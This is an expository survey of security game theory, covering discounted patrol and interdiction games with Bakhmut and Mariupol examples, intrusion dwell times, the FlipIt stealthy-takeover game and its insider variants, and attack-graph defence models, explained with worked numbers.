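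Suppose γ is 0.9 and a convoy has an even chance of getting through on a 5-step route. The route is worth 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.295. Arriving after 10 steps is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, so a 10-step route is as good only if the convoy gets through about 85 per cent of the time. A 12-step route is worth less than the 5-step one even if it is completely safe, because 0.9¹² is about 0.28.

In a layered graph, the value of a path depends on the node where it ends. A convoy that left at step 5 and one that left at step 10 therefore have to end in different nodes. Černý and colleagues arrange this with extra nodes, called sinks, that lie off the map:

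1. There is one sink for each possible exit time.
2. An attacker who reaches an exit at time *t* can step into the sink for time *t*.
3. The patrol can't enter a sink, so an attacker who has left is safe.
4. The path stays in the same sink until the last layer, where it scores γᵗ. An attacker who reaches an exit only in the last layer scores γ to the power of that time.

On a 2×2 grid with the exit one street from the start, an attacker gets γ for going straight there and γ² for waiting one step first. The sinks add at most one node per time step to each layer, while the bomb-planting game needs another copy of the whole map for each step of set-up.

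### Two streets and a detour

The delay factor changes the patrol's behaviour as well as the convoy's. Suppose a convoy can reach a town by either of two 5-step streets or by a 10-step detour. One patrol can watch only one of the three roads, and it always stops a convoy on that road. The table gives the equilibrium for three delay factors.

| γ | Patrol watches the detour | Convoy takes the detour | Chance of capture | Convoy's average payoff |
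|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 46% | 29% | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.16 |

At γ = 0.9, a convoy that takes the detour loses two-thirds of its cargo's value by the time it arrives, so the patrol almost ignores the detour and the convoy uses it nearly half the time. The patrol makes fewer captures than at γ = 1, but the convoy's payoff is less than half what it was there, which is delayed interdiction in the sense of slowing an adversary down.

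At γ = 0.8, the detour is worth too little for the convoy ever to take it. The convoy chooses between the two streets with equal probability and has an even chance of being captured. It stops using the detour once γ falls below about 0.87, where γ⁵ equals one half. A convoy in a great hurry therefore uses fewer routes, which makes the game easier to solve.

### Supply runs into Bakhmut

Černý and colleagues tested logistical interdiction on a map of Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, based on the battle lines of 2 March 2023. The map has 721 nodes and 1,229 edges. Ukrainian supply carriers are the "attacker", which here means only that they are trying to get through. They enter at one of two points in the west and try to reach any of three equally valuable places at the front. The Russian side is the "defender", which starts at one of several points and can use the same roads.

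They solved the game for different lengths and delay factors (γ). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 made both sides' strategies more complex, as did lengthening the game from 85 steps to 110, though less so. Each step covers 200 metres of road, so a two-kilometre detour takes ten steps. This reduces the cargo's value by 65 per cent at γ = 0.9 but only about 10 per cent at 0.99, which makes many more roundabout routes worthwhile for the carriers.

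On the Bakhmut map, games with a higher γ also tended to take longer to solve, but the effect was weaker than on a small grid. The two sides start far apart and spend much of the game driving towards the front, and their choices matter only once they are close enough to meet. For the same reason, a longer game on this map was only slightly harder to solve, although it had far more routes.

The experiment shows that the solver can handle a real map of this size. We can learn much less from it about the battle, because the Russian side in the model is a single unit that has to drive to a meeting point, while artillery and drones can hit a road without travelling along it.

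### Several trucks and several goods

A model in which the adversary strikes roads directly suits such attacks better. *Contested Logistics* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024) lets the adversary cut a set of links, within a budget, before the vehicles set out. The links stay cut for the whole game, and any vehicle that tries to cross one is lost with its load.

The supplier has trucks, trains and planes, each with its own speed, capacity and network, and they can leave goods in warehouses for one another. Each vehicle has its own layered graph. The supplier fixes all the routes without knowing which links the adversary will cut, then learns which links are cut and decides what to load. A truck whose route leads to a cut link can therefore still carry goods as far as a warehouse before that link.

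The payoff counts complete sets of goods. If every soldier needs boots, a rifle and a helmet, then 20 pairs of boots, 20 rifles and 5 helmets equip only 5 soldiers. The payoff has no delay factor, so a delivery in the first hour counts the same as one just before the deadline. Time matters only because a slow vehicle makes fewer trips.

One test used a map of southern Britain from a Second World War video game, with two trains, two trucks and an adversary who could cut two links. One train ran the same way in all the supplier's plans, so the adversary could have destroyed it every time, but left it alone 39 per cent of the time. That train made one long trip with a single load. The other train and the trucks worked over shorter distances and could deliver more in the same time, so cutting their links sometimes did more damage.

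Another test was based on Ukraine's 7 January 2024 attack on a rail bridge connecting occupied Mariupol with Russia. Russia was the supplier, with one train, one truck and one plane, and Ukraine cut the links. The map came from public data, but the stocks, demands and speeds were hypothetical. The table shows what the supplier achieved when it planned for one number of cuts and the adversary made a different number.

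| Supplier plans for | No cuts | 1 cut | 2 cuts | 3 cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 cut | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 2 cuts | 1.44 | 1.12 | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| 3 cuts | 1.32 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

A supplier who plans for three cuts when none occur loses about 18 per cent of the best possible result, while one who plans for none loses everything if the adversary can make two. A supplier who is unsure of the adversary's strength should therefore plan for too many cuts rather than too few.

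The supplier also did badly with the rule of thumb of finding several good plans that share as few links as possible and picking one at random. In Britain this never reached half the equilibrium value, and around Mariupol it reached at most 69 per cent. Spreading the routes out is not enough if the adversary can still find a pair of links that many of the plans need. These maps were small, however (17 nodes around Mariupol), and finding the equilibrium is NP-hard.

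### One driver on a large map

The route-planning game that Černý and colleagues published in 2025 returns to a single vehicle to handle maps with tens of thousands of nodes. It adds penalties for damaged links to the travel time, so each minute counts the same however long the journey has already been. A delay factor would instead reduce the remaining value by a fixed share at each step.

The two approaches are closely related, because taking logarithms turns γᵗ into *t* × log γ, which is a fixed penalty per step. The penalties for attacks also roughly follow the logarithms of the survival chances. An attack on a bridge destroys the vehicle half the time and carries a penalty of 3, while an attack on an ordinary road destroys it a fifth of the time and carries a penalty of 1. The survival chances are 0.5 and 0.8, and their logarithms have a ratio of about 3 to 1. The method can't represent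 an attack that always succeeds, because the survival chance would be zero, and the logarithm of zero is negative infinity.

The next table gives the vehicle's chance of getting through when the opponent has the largest budget tested. The California routes link bases in a US Marine Corps training scenario, and the Ukraine route runs from Kramatorsk to the front at Niu-York.

| Route | Fastest road every time | Cautious road every time | Randomised routes |
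|---|---|---|---|
| Miramar to Carlsbad | 3% | 10% | 70% |
| Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad | 2% | No better than the fastest | 29% |
| Kramatorsk to Niu-York | 8% | 20% | 71% |

The cautious road avoids bridges but is just as predictable, so an opponent who expects it can concentrate every attack there. The figures for the fixed roads assume such an opponent, so a driver who takes the fastest road once, when nobody expects it, may do much better than 8 per cent. Randomising helps least on the way from Twentynine Palms, where every route passes through a few bottlenecks.

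The solver minimises the average penalty, which is not quite the same as maximising the average chance of getting through. A plan made for the wrong budget therefore sometimes gets the driver through slightly more often than the plan made for the right one. Against an opponent with a budget of 1, a driver from Kramatorsk gets through 90 per cent of the time with the plan for a budget of 2 and 88 per cent with the plan for a budget of 1. Larger errors in the assumed budget hurt the driver here too. If the driver plans for a budget of 1 and the opponent has 6, the chance of getting through falls to 42 per cent.

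### Staying as long as possible

When γ is above 1, the payoff grows the longer the attacker stays, but the patrol may catch the attacker during each extra step. With γ = 1.1, one more step multiplies the payoff by 1.1, so the gain and the risk balance when the chance of capture is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. An attacker who could leave safely now should stay if the risk is lower than that. Staying can also be better at a higher risk if safer steps follow. One step with a 15 per cent risk followed by five safe ones gives an expected payoff about 1.5 times that of leaving now (0.85 × 1.1⁶).

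If the patrol has a constant 5 per cent chance of catching the attacker at each step, it is worth staying until the end. The patrol catches the attacker 64 per cent of the time over 20 steps, but the gains from successful stays make up for the failures, and the average payoff is 2.4 times the payoff from leaving at once.

The attacker has to be hard to predict to keep the risk low. Suppose an attacker can hide in any of 12 rooms, a patrol checks one room per step, and both can get from any room to any other in one step. If the attacker picks a room at random and stays there, the patrol can check a new room each time, so the probability that it has found the attacker after *t* steps is *t*/12. The average payoff, 1.1ᵗ × (1 − *t*/12), is highest after one or two steps, at just under 1.01, so the attacker should leave then.

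An intruder who picks a new room at random at every step runs a risk of 1 in 12 (about 8.3 per cent) each time, whatever the patrol does. This is just under the limit, so the intruder gains by staying. A stay of ten steps is worth 1.09 on average, against 0.43 for ten steps in a single room. With ten rooms instead of 12, the risk would be 10 per cent and the intruder should leave at once.

This makes the game harder to solve. An intruder who stays in one place has 12 plans, while one who can move for ten steps has about 62 billion. An equilibrium can use only some of these plans, but it must use enough that no single patrol route meets many of them.

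Tests by Černý and colleagues on a 5×5 grid fit this explanation. The patrol started in the centre and the attacker in a bottom corner, and the exits were the two top corners. For each random version of the map, they varied only γ, from 0.8 to 1.2. With a low γ, the attacker rushed for an exit and worried less about capture. As γ approached 1, the attacker randomised over more routes. Above 1, the solving time rose sharply, together with the number of routes in the equilibrium.

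The deadline also shapes these long stays, because an attacker still inside when time runs out gets nothing. Both players know the deadline, so if the attacker always left at the last moment, the patrol could ignore the rest of the map and go to one of the two exits. The attacker therefore has to vary the departure time as well as the route. A real raiding party or spy usually has no such deadline.

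### How long computer intruders stay

Černý and colleagues give two examples of games with γ above 1: raiding parties and advanced persistent threats, which steal secrets for as long as they can before leaving. They didn't test the game on a computer network. The best evidence on how long real intrusions last comes from security companies that victims call in. These companies measure dwell time, the time between the break-in and its discovery.

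Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the Google-owned security firm's investigations in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got IT jobs at the victim's company. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies install on network equipment, lasted 393 days on average. Sophos, another security company, found a median of only three days, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026* (2026).

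These figures give a rough idea of how large γ must be for staying to be worthwhile. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, a median of 122 days means a daily risk of about 0.6 per cent, so staying is worthwhile if the value of the intrusion grows by more than about 0.6 per cent a day. With a median of 14 days, the daily risk is 4.8 per cent, and the value would have to grow by about 5 per cent a day.

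The short dwell times are a poor measure of risk, however, because some intruders reveal themselves. Mandiant found that in 44 per cent of ransomware cases, where criminals lock up a victim's data and demand money, the victim first learnt of the intrusion from the attackers. In the game, that counts as a successful exit. The long dwell times may be too low, because they leave out intrusions that nobody has found.

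*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes criminals as optimising for immediate impact and spies for persistence. The median time between one criminal group's break-in and the next group's arrival fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A delay factor γ below 1 for criminals and above 1 for spies captures this contrast well.

### What an intruder keeps

The game is a poor model of computer intrusions when the defender catches the attacker. In the game, a caught attacker gets nothing, but evicting an intruder from a network doesn't undo the theft of files. In one group of cases, Sophos (2025) found a median of about 73 hours from the start of the attack to data theft, and a median of 2.7 hours from the theft to detection. Fadilpašić (2026) reports that almost half of ransomware victims lose data before they detect the intrusion. The BRICKSTORM intruders went after source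 code and other intellectual property, according to Assured (2025).

Counting what an intruder takes over time can change which defence is better. Suppose an intruder plans to stay for 100 days and copies one file a day. One security team always finds the intruder on the last day. Another finds half of all intruders on the first day and never finds the rest. In the persistent threat game, the first team always succeeds and the second fails half the time. If the intruder keeps the files, the first team loses about 100 files per intrusion, while the second loses about 50 on average.

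An intruder who loses nothing on eviction has no reason to leave early, however high the risk, unless discovery causes some other loss, such as exposing tools or methods that the intruder wants to use elsewhere. A payoff of zero on capture fits a burglar whom the police catch with the stolen goods.

A layered graph could represent gains that the intruder keeps. The payoff for a pair of routes would be the total value the intruder collects before the routes first meet, which is easy to calculate. The double oracle algorithm would still work, but its searches would have to record when each pair of routes first meets, not just whether they do. This would slow down the slowest part of the algorithm.

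Defenders also may not know what they have lost. Google Cloud links BRICKSTORM to a group with suspected ties to China and says the group's methods of stealing data leave little or no trace. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so after an intrusion of 393 days they can't tell how the intruder got in. According to Kutscher, BRICKSTORM routinely survives restarts and standard clean-ups, so the intruder may still be there, whereas in the game a single meeting between patrol and intruder ends the threat for good.

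## Taking control in secret: the FlipIt game

The persistent threat game ends when the patrol meets the intruder, but a real intruder can break in again. FlipIt models this repeated contest. Two players compete for one resource, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a server. Either can seize it at any moment by making a move, but each move reduces that player's payoff. Neither can see who holds the resource without moving.

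The game grew out of a 2011 break-in at RSA, a company that makes tokens that other firms' employees use to prove their identity when they log in. According to *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), the intruders' final aim was reportedly to steal military secrets or intellectual property from organisations that relied on the tokens. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues) recounts that attackers tried the same year to use information stolen from RSA against the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Three of FlipIt's four inventors worked at RSA's laboratories, and the fourth, Ronald Rivest, at MIT. They assume that attackers will sometimes take over a system completely, including its secret keys, without anybody noticing at once, so the defender has to decide how often to take it back.

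### Control time, move cost and net benefit

The game runs forever, and the defender holds the resource at the start. A move hands the resource to whoever makes it. If that player already held it, the move was a waste of money. Three quantities determine the score:

- Control time is the fraction of the time that a player holds the resource.
- Move cost is the price of one move, measured in control time. If the unit is a day, a move cost of 2 means that a move costs as much as two days of control are worth. The defender's cost is *k* and the attacker's is *K*.
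- Net benefit is control time minus move cost times the number of moves per unit of time.

A defender who holds an account 80 per cent of the time and resets the password every ten days, losing the equivalent of one day's control each time, has a net benefit of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

The game is not zero-sum because each move has a cost for the player who makes it. Both players would be better off if they moved half as often and kept the same shares of control time.

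### Two players who move at regular intervals

In the simplest version, each player moves at fixed intervals and picks the first moment at random. Suppose the defender moves *a* times a day and the attacker *b* times a day, with *b* lower than *a*. The attacker's control time follows in four steps:

1. The gap between two of the defender's moves lasts 1/*a* days.
2. The attacker moves during a given gap with probability *b*/*a*, and never twice, because the attacker's moves are further apart than the defender's.
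3. Since the starting moment was random, the attacker's move is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap. An attacker who moves therefore holds the resource for half the gap on average.
4. Overall, the attacker holds the resource *b*/*a* × 1/2 = *b*/(2*a*) of the time.

The defender's net benefit is 1 − *b*/(2*a*) − *ka*, and the attacker's is *b*/(2*a*) − *Kb*, which equals *b* × (1/(2*a*) − *K*).

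Now suppose *k* is smaller than *K*. If the defender moves more often than 1/(2*K*), the bracket is negative, so attacking has a negative payoff and the attacker should stop. If the defender moves less often than that, the attacker should speed up until it moves more often than the defender. If the defender's rate *a* is exactly 1/(2*K*), the attacker's payoff is zero at any rate slower than the defender's, and only then is the attacker willing to move at such a rate.

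In equilibrium, the defender must also have no reason to change that rate. If the defender moves slightly more often, each extra move costs *k* and reduces the attacker's control time by *b*/(2*a*²). These are equal when *b* = 2*ka*², and substituting *a* = 1/(2*K*) gives *b* = *k*/(2*K*²). At these rates, which form the Nash equilibrium, the defender's net benefit is 1 − *k*/*K* and the attacker's is zero.

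With *k* = 1 and *K* = 2, the defender moves every four days and the attacker every eight. Suppose an account is worth $10 a day to whoever controls it, a password reset costs $10 of somebody's time, and stealing the password costs $20. In eight days the defender resets the password twice, for $20, and controls the account for six days, worth $60. That leaves $40, half of what the account is worth over the eight days. The attacker spends $20 to control it for two days, worth $20, and breaks even.

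When the defender's moves are cheaper, how often the defender moves depends only on the attacker's cost. If stealing the password became twice as expensive, the defender could reset it half as often. When the two costs are equal, each player holds the resource half the time, but the cost of moving cancels the gain. When the attacker's moves are cheaper, how often the attacker moves depends only on the defender's cost, and the defender's net benefit is zero.

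A defender who can publicly commit to a pace of resets does better. If the defender in the example announces resets slightly more often than every four days, an attacker who believes it gives up, and the defender's net benefit rises from 0.5 to nearly 0.75. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because once the attacker has gone, the defender would like to stop resetting, and the attacker would then return. Commitment helps even if attacks are cheaper than resets. With *k* = 1 and *K* = 0.8, it raises the defender's net benefit from zero to about 0.375. If an attack costs less than about 54 per cent of what a reset costs, driving the attacker out is too expensive, and the defender does better to announce a slower pace and tolerate some attacks. This still leaves a small net benefit of *K*/(8*k*).

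### An attacker who learns the timing

If the attacker can't learn when the defender moves, the best way to space a given number of moves is evenly. Van Dijk and colleagues compare even spacing with renewal strategies, in which a player draws the length of each gap independently from the same probability distribution. Against an opponent who uses either kind of strategy, evenly spaced moves always beat a renewal strategy with the same average gap. If every gap lasts four days, an attacker who strikes at a random moment keeps control for two days on average. If half the gaps last one day and half last seven, the average gap is still four days, but seven-eighths of random attacks fall in a long gap, so the attacker keeps control for 3.1 days on average.

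Attackers can often learn the timing, however. Someone with a stolen password finds out about a reset when the password stops working, and company rules often fix the interval at 90 days. After seeing one reset, the attacker can steal the new password right after each later reset. In the example with resets every four days, the attacker then spends 2 to gain 4 each time. The defender controls the account for almost no time and still bears the cost of the resets.

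The defender can respond by resetting more often than every two days, so that control for the whole time between resets is worth less to the attacker than the cost of an attack. This is twice as often as needed against an attacker who doesn't know the timing, and it leaves the defender a net benefit of 0.5.

The alternative is an exponential strategy, a renewal strategy in which the chance of a reset in the next hour is always the same, however long ago the last one was, so knowing when it happened doesn't help the attacker. The attacker's best reply is to move at regular intervals, or to give up if the average gap between resets is no longer than *K*. In the example, that again means a reset every two days on average and a net benefit of 0.5.

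So at these costs randomness doesn't save the defender any money, but it makes errors less harmful. If the defender assumes an attack costs 2 when it really costs 1.9, an attacker who knows the fixed two-day rhythm takes over after every reset, and the defender's net benefit falls from 0.5 to −0.5. Against random resets at the same average rate, the attacker does best to move only about every 9.5 days and holds the account 21 per cent of the time, so the defender's net benefit is still 0.29.

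Simulations in *FlipIt* showed that the defender does better by waiting a fixed time after each reset and then an additional random time. At *K* = 2*k*, this delay raised the defender's net benefit from 0.5 to 0.72. In the units of the example, the defender waits 2.4 days and then another 1.2 on average, so the resets are almost twice as far apart, and the attacker still gives up. But the attacker in this version learns about a reset only by attacking again. One who could detect resets at no cost would strike right after each one, gaining an average of 3.6 days of control at a cost of 2. The best renewal strategy against an attacker who learns the timing was still an open problem when *FlipIt* appeared. *QFlip* (2019) uses reinforcement learning to play adaptively, so that a program finds out by trial and error when to move.

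### Password resets and key changes in dollars

Bowers and colleagues made the rough assumption that a company e-mail account was worth $2 a day to either side and that a password reset cost $17, the price of a help-desk call in one company. Stolen e-mail passwords sold for between $4 and $30 on criminal markets in 2008. The table shows the defender's best exponential strategy at four of these password prices, against an attacker who learns the timing of resets.

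| Cost of a stolen password | Average time between resets | Time between attacks | Defender's net benefit per day | Attacker's net benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 289 days | 35 days | $0.06 | $1.77 |
| $18 | 66 days | 42 days | $0.27 | $1.05 |
| $20 | 10 days | No attacks | $0.30 | 0 |
| $30 | 15 days | No attacks | $0.87 | 0 |

At $4 the defender has almost given up the account, because a new password would soon be stolen too. Between $18 and $20 the recommended time between resets drops abruptly from two months to ten days, though the defender's net benefit hardly changes. If the defender plans for $20 but the attacker pays $18, the attacker doesn't give up, and the defender loses about $0.20 a day. The opposite mistake loses less than a cent compared with the best plan. Planning for $18 is therefore safer, but it leaves the attacker in control nearly three-quarters of the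 time, which few companies would accept. The $2 value probably leaves out much of the harm that an intruder can do with an account.

Their second example is a company with 10,000 keys that protect employees' documents. Stealing all the keys costs the attacker $10,000 and brings in $40,000 a year, or $4 per key, so a theft pays for itself in three months. If the attacker learns when the keys change, the company should change them at least every three months. Otherwise, every six months is enough. A new key costs $1, so hiding the timing reduces the yearly cost per key from $4 to $2. Both are small compared with the $200 a year that a stolen key would cost the company.

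System designers are advised to lower the cost of their own moves and raise the cost of the attacker's. Restoring a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on a shared physical one) from a clean copy takes a couple of minutes, whereas a physical machine needs all its software reinstalled. Bowers and colleagues also suggest splitting a key across several servers, so that the attacker has to break into all of them. Since the equilibrium depends on the ratio of the two players' costs, splitting the key helps only if it raises the attacker's cost by a larger factor than the defender's.

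### Attackers who notice each security update

A later model by Zhang, Zheng and Shroff (2015), in *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, changes what the attacker can see. The attacker sees every defensive move immediately, while the defender sees nothing. An attack takes a random time to succeed, and a defensive move stops it even if it is still in progress. Each of several independent servers has its own value, and each side has a limit on how much it can do at a time.

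Here too, the defender does best to move at regular intervals. The attacker sees every move, so irregular timing would hide nothing, and even gaps waste the least effort. The three authors prove that a periodic defence is a best response to an attacker who draws each waiting time independently from the same distribution, and that such an attack is also a best response to a periodic defence.

The limit on moves forces the defender to choose between servers. Suppose server A is worth 3 a day and takes five days to break into, while server B is worth 1 a day and takes ten. The defender can clean one server every ten days, and the attacker starts a new attack immediately after each cleaning at negligible cost. Cleaning A gives five safe days worth 15, and cleaning B gives ten safe days worth 10. The defender should therefore always clean A, which is then safe half the time, and leave B to the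 attacker. Alternating between the two would protect an average of 1.25 a day instead of 1.5.

In *Stealthy Attacks with Insider Information*, by Feng, Zheng and colleagues, the attacker learns of each security update after a random delay and then attacks instantly. If the next update comes first, the attacker misses the chance. The delay makes randomness necessary again, because an attacker can work out a fixed period from a few late observations. For example, if the attacker has noticed updates that were made on days 60, 120 and 210, the gaps of 60 and 90 days are both multiples of 30, so the period is 30 days or a fraction of that. The defender therefore updates at exponentially distributed intervals.

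The paper's formula for the damage contains a mistake, though. It subtracts the average delay from the average gap between updates, so if both are ten days, it gives the attacker no control. In fact, the system is safe for ten days on average until the attacker notices the last update, and then compromised for ten days on average until the next one, so the attacker controls it half the time. The exact thresholds and payoffs in the paper are therefore unreliable.

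### Insiders who help either side

Feng and colleagues add an employee whom the attacker approaches in secret. The employee, who has a share in the organisation's payoff, can report each update to the attacker for a fee, which shortens the delay, or quietly strengthen the defence, which lengthens it. In the paper's numerical examples, an employee with a share of 0.2 tended to help the attacker, while one with a share of 0.8 tended to help the defender. The figures come from the faulty formula, but this pattern makes sense, because someone with a large stake loses more from a break-in than the attacker is likely to pay. Feng and colleagues advise watching less powerful employees more closely, since attackers are more likely to approach them.

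*BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) returns to players who move at regular intervals and adds an insider who takes or leaks a share γ of the resource while the defender holds it. (This γ is not the delay factor.) The defender doesn't know whether the insider is malicious and steals for personal gain, corrupt and paid by the attacker to steal, or merely careless.

If the insider is known to be careless, the defender's net benefit is 1 − γ − *k*/*K*, provided that this is positive, and zero otherwise. With *k* = 1 and *K* = 2, a leak of γ = 1/4 reduces the benefit from 0.5 to 0.25. The attacker also moves more often, every six days instead of every eight. The leak makes the resource worth less to the defender, who would move less often if the attacks didn't become more frequent.

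A lower cost of defence can hurt the defender when the insider is malicious. Such an insider steals only if the defender controls the resource often enough to make the theft worthwhile. Suppose this requires the defender to be in control more than 80 per cent of the time, and the insider can take at most 30 per cent of the resource. With *k* = 1 and *K* = 2, the defender is in control 75 per cent of the time, so the insider does nothing and the defender's net benefit is 0.5. If *k* falls to 0.5, the defender's control rises above 80 per cent, the insider starts to steal, and the net benefit drops to 0.45.

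When the insider's type is unknown, Jiao and colleagues calculate one level of theft for all three types. This is less convincing than their cases with a known type, because a real insider knows whether they are malicious or corrupt and would choose accordingly. It also leads to the odd-looking result that the probability of a careless insider has no effect on the equilibrium.

### People playing FlipIt

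In *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game*, Nochenson and Grossklags (2013) had 310 people in the United States play online. Each played six 20-second rounds, the first for practice, against a program that moved at a fixed interval of between one and five seconds. Some players learned nothing about the program beforehand, and others learned its exact interval and the time of its first move. The best reply was to move just after the program each time, so the players were like attackers facing a defender who moves at fixed intervals.

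Players improved with practice, though older players improved less. Players' results also depended on how much they knew about the program. *The Positive Impact of Task Familiarity, Risk Propensity and Need-for-Cognition* (Grossklags, 2019) reports two studies with 461 people and finds that practice, a taste for risk and a liking for hard thinking all helped. But a 20-second round tests players' sense of rhythm as much as their judgement. A security manager who resets passwords four times a year gets very little practice, and the opponent may change its timing in response.

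### What the resource has to be like

In FlipIt, every move succeeds immediately. Real clean-ups can fail, and BRICKSTORM, the backdoor described in the previous section, survives the standard ones. If a clean-up works only half the time, each effective one costs twice as much on average. The gaps between effective clean-ups also become uneven, which helps the attacker even more. Some attacks also need a stronger response than others. A patch may stop an attacker who used a known flaw, but an attacker who used an unreported flaw can survive it, and the defender then has to reinstall the software. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest both complications as extensions.

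Another assumption is that each day of control is worth the same. This suits a hijacked server that sends spam or a mailbox that receives new messages every day, but not a customer database that an intruder can copy in an hour, because a reset the next day protects only the records added later. Such an intruder also has little reason to come back, so the defender should spend more on preventing the first break-in than on regular resets. Some versions of the game give later control less value, much like a delay factor below 1.

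The players must also hold the whole resource or none of it. *FlipThem* extends the game to several resources, with one version where the attacker has to take all of them and another where any one is enough. According to *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024), which moves the contest onto a network, others have added versions where the attacker needs a threshold number between one and all.

Finally, the defender in the basic game has no alarms and learns about a takeover only by making a move, if at all. That is too pessimistic for a company that monitors its network. The median intrusion in Mandiant's cases was discovered after 14 days. An alarm would let the defender move after a takeover instead of on a schedule. The model's strategy of driving the attacker out with frequent resets also requires an estimate of the attacker's costs and gains. These are easier to estimate for a criminal who sells passwords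 at market prices than for a spy agency, which may keep attacking at a loss for years.

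## An intruder who moves through a network unseen

In FlipIt, one player or the other controls the whole system at any given time. But an intruder in a company network usually starts on an unimportant machine, such as an employee's laptop, and moves from machine to machine towards something valuable. A defender who finds the intruder early may lose only the laptop, but has to decide where to look without knowing how far the intruder has got.

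### Attack graphs

An attack graph maps the ways an intruder can move through a network. Its nodes are positions the intruder can hold, such as "can run programs on the web server" or "can read every file in the database". Its edges are exploits, the steps that lead from one position to another, and its paths end at the asset the defender wants to protect. Each exploit has preconditions. In Vorobeychik and Pritchard's model, for instance, an intruder has to compromise a machine before finding out which others it connects to, and needs somebody's credentials to log in as a normal user. Vorobeychik and Pritchard take the exploits from a public database of known flaws and use a scanner's reports to decide which machines have those flaws.

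Rass, König and Schauer (2022), in *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory*, a corrected version of a 2017 paper, use a network of three machines. The intruder can run programs on machine 0 and wants full control of machine 2. The machines accept file transfers and remote commands from one another, and some of their programs are vulnerable to a buffer overflow, in which an intruder sends a program more data than it has room for to make it run the intruder's code. Even this small network has eight attack paths.

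All eight end with a buffer overflow on machine 2, so a reliable patch for that flaw would block them all. But there may be no patch yet, or the program may have a similar flaw that nobody has found. The intruder may also have already used the flaw and left a backdoor, in which case the patch comes too late.

### When experts disagree about the damage

The defender in this game therefore can't say what a defence will achieve, even against a known attack. Rass and colleagues measure the danger by how close the intruder is to the target: two steps or fewer is high risk, and three to six is medium. An intruder with a foothold on machine 1 may be two or three steps away, depending on the route, so one competent expert could rate the risk high and another medium.

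This game uses a whole probability distribution for each combination of defence and attack, where an ordinary game would use one number. The defender builds each distribution by asking several experts and counting their answers. Given two distributions, the defender prefers the one with the lower chance of the worst category. If those chances are equal, the defender compares the next-worst category, and so on.

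By this rule, a defence with a 9 per cent chance of high damage and a 91 per cent chance of medium damage beats one with a 10 per cent chance of high damage and a 90 per cent chance of low damage. Most people would probably pick the second. The rule suits an organisation that can absorb any amount of medium damage but not a disaster.

In a small example, six experts rate two defences against two kinds of attack. Some experts skipped some questions.

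| | Buffer overflow | Remote access |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the software | 1 high, 3 medium, 2 low | 3 high, 1 medium, 1 low |
| Switch off services | 3 high, 1 medium | 3 medium, 2 low |

Patching works better against buffer overflows and switching off services works better against remote access, so the defender should randomise between them. Rass and colleagues calculate that the defender should patch with probability 0.875 and switch off services with probability 0.125, or about one day in eight.

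The experts' answers alone give a different result. If the defender patches with probability *p*, the chance of high damage is *p*/6 + 3(1 − *p*)/4 from a buffer overflow and 3*p*/5 from remote access. Both are 38 per cent at *p* ≈ 0.63. If the defender patched 87.5 per cent of the time, an attacker using remote access would cause high damage 52.5 per cent of the time.

The difference comes from a smoothing step. Before solving the game, Rass and colleagues replace each answer with a small bell curve, which is narrower and taller where the experts agree. Three of the four answers about switching off services against a buffer overflow were "high", and the tall curve there makes this risk look more than four times as large as in the case where three of five answers were "high". The curves also extend beyond "high", and Rass and colleagues treat that part as the risk from flaws that nobody knows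 about yet. But its size depends on the width of the curves and on how pessimistic the experts are, neither of which measures how many unknown flaws the software has.

The game is zero-sum, although real intruders may have goals other than causing the most damage. The zero-sum assumption is cautious because the defender's equilibrium strategy limits the damage from any attack on the list, whatever the attacker's motives.

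### Cutting the rope

The expert ratings capture the intruder's movement only implicitly, in the payoffs. Stefan Rass later worked with others on Cut-The-Rope, a game that models the movement directly. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) summarises the game. The intruder picks a path to the target and advances along it while the defender is away, leaving a backdoor at every node. When the defender returns and checks a node with a backdoor, the defender removes it, and the intruder falls back to the previous node. The defender doesn't know where the intruder is, so the defender imagines a copy of the intruder at every possible node, all moving towards the target at once.

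The intruder takes a random number of steps between visits. Suppose steps and visits both come at random moments, with two steps on average between visits. The next event is then a step with probability 2/3, and the chance of at least *n* steps before the next visit is (2/3)ⁿ, or 44 per cent for two steps and 13 per cent for five.

A network has a single path from a laptop to a mail server, then a file server, then a database, and the intruder is equally likely to be on any of the first three. If the defender checks nothing, the chance that the intruder reaches the database before the next visit is 2/3 from the file server, 4/9 from the mail server and 8/27 from the laptop, or 47 per cent on average. Checking the file server reduces the average to 40 per cent. Checking the mail server reduces it to 30 per cent, because an intruder who has already reached the file server also loses the connection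 and must restart from the laptop. On a network with several paths, the intruder would take another path if the defender always checked the mail server, so the defender has to vary the checks.

### Sensors, and what the intruder knows about them

Kouam and Rass let the intruder scout the network first and choose the next step at each node, instead of committing to a path. The defender checks for intruders by placing sensors on a fixed number of nodes, and a sensor catches any intruder who reaches it. The defender returns at random times, but Kouam and Rass rule out placing the sensors at random, arguing that the people who run company networks need clear instructions.

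A sensor catches intruders who have not yet passed it, so it belongs closer to the target than a spot check does. On the path to the database, a sensor on the file server would stop every intruder. In the larger networks tested, the best sensor positions also tended to be close to the targets.

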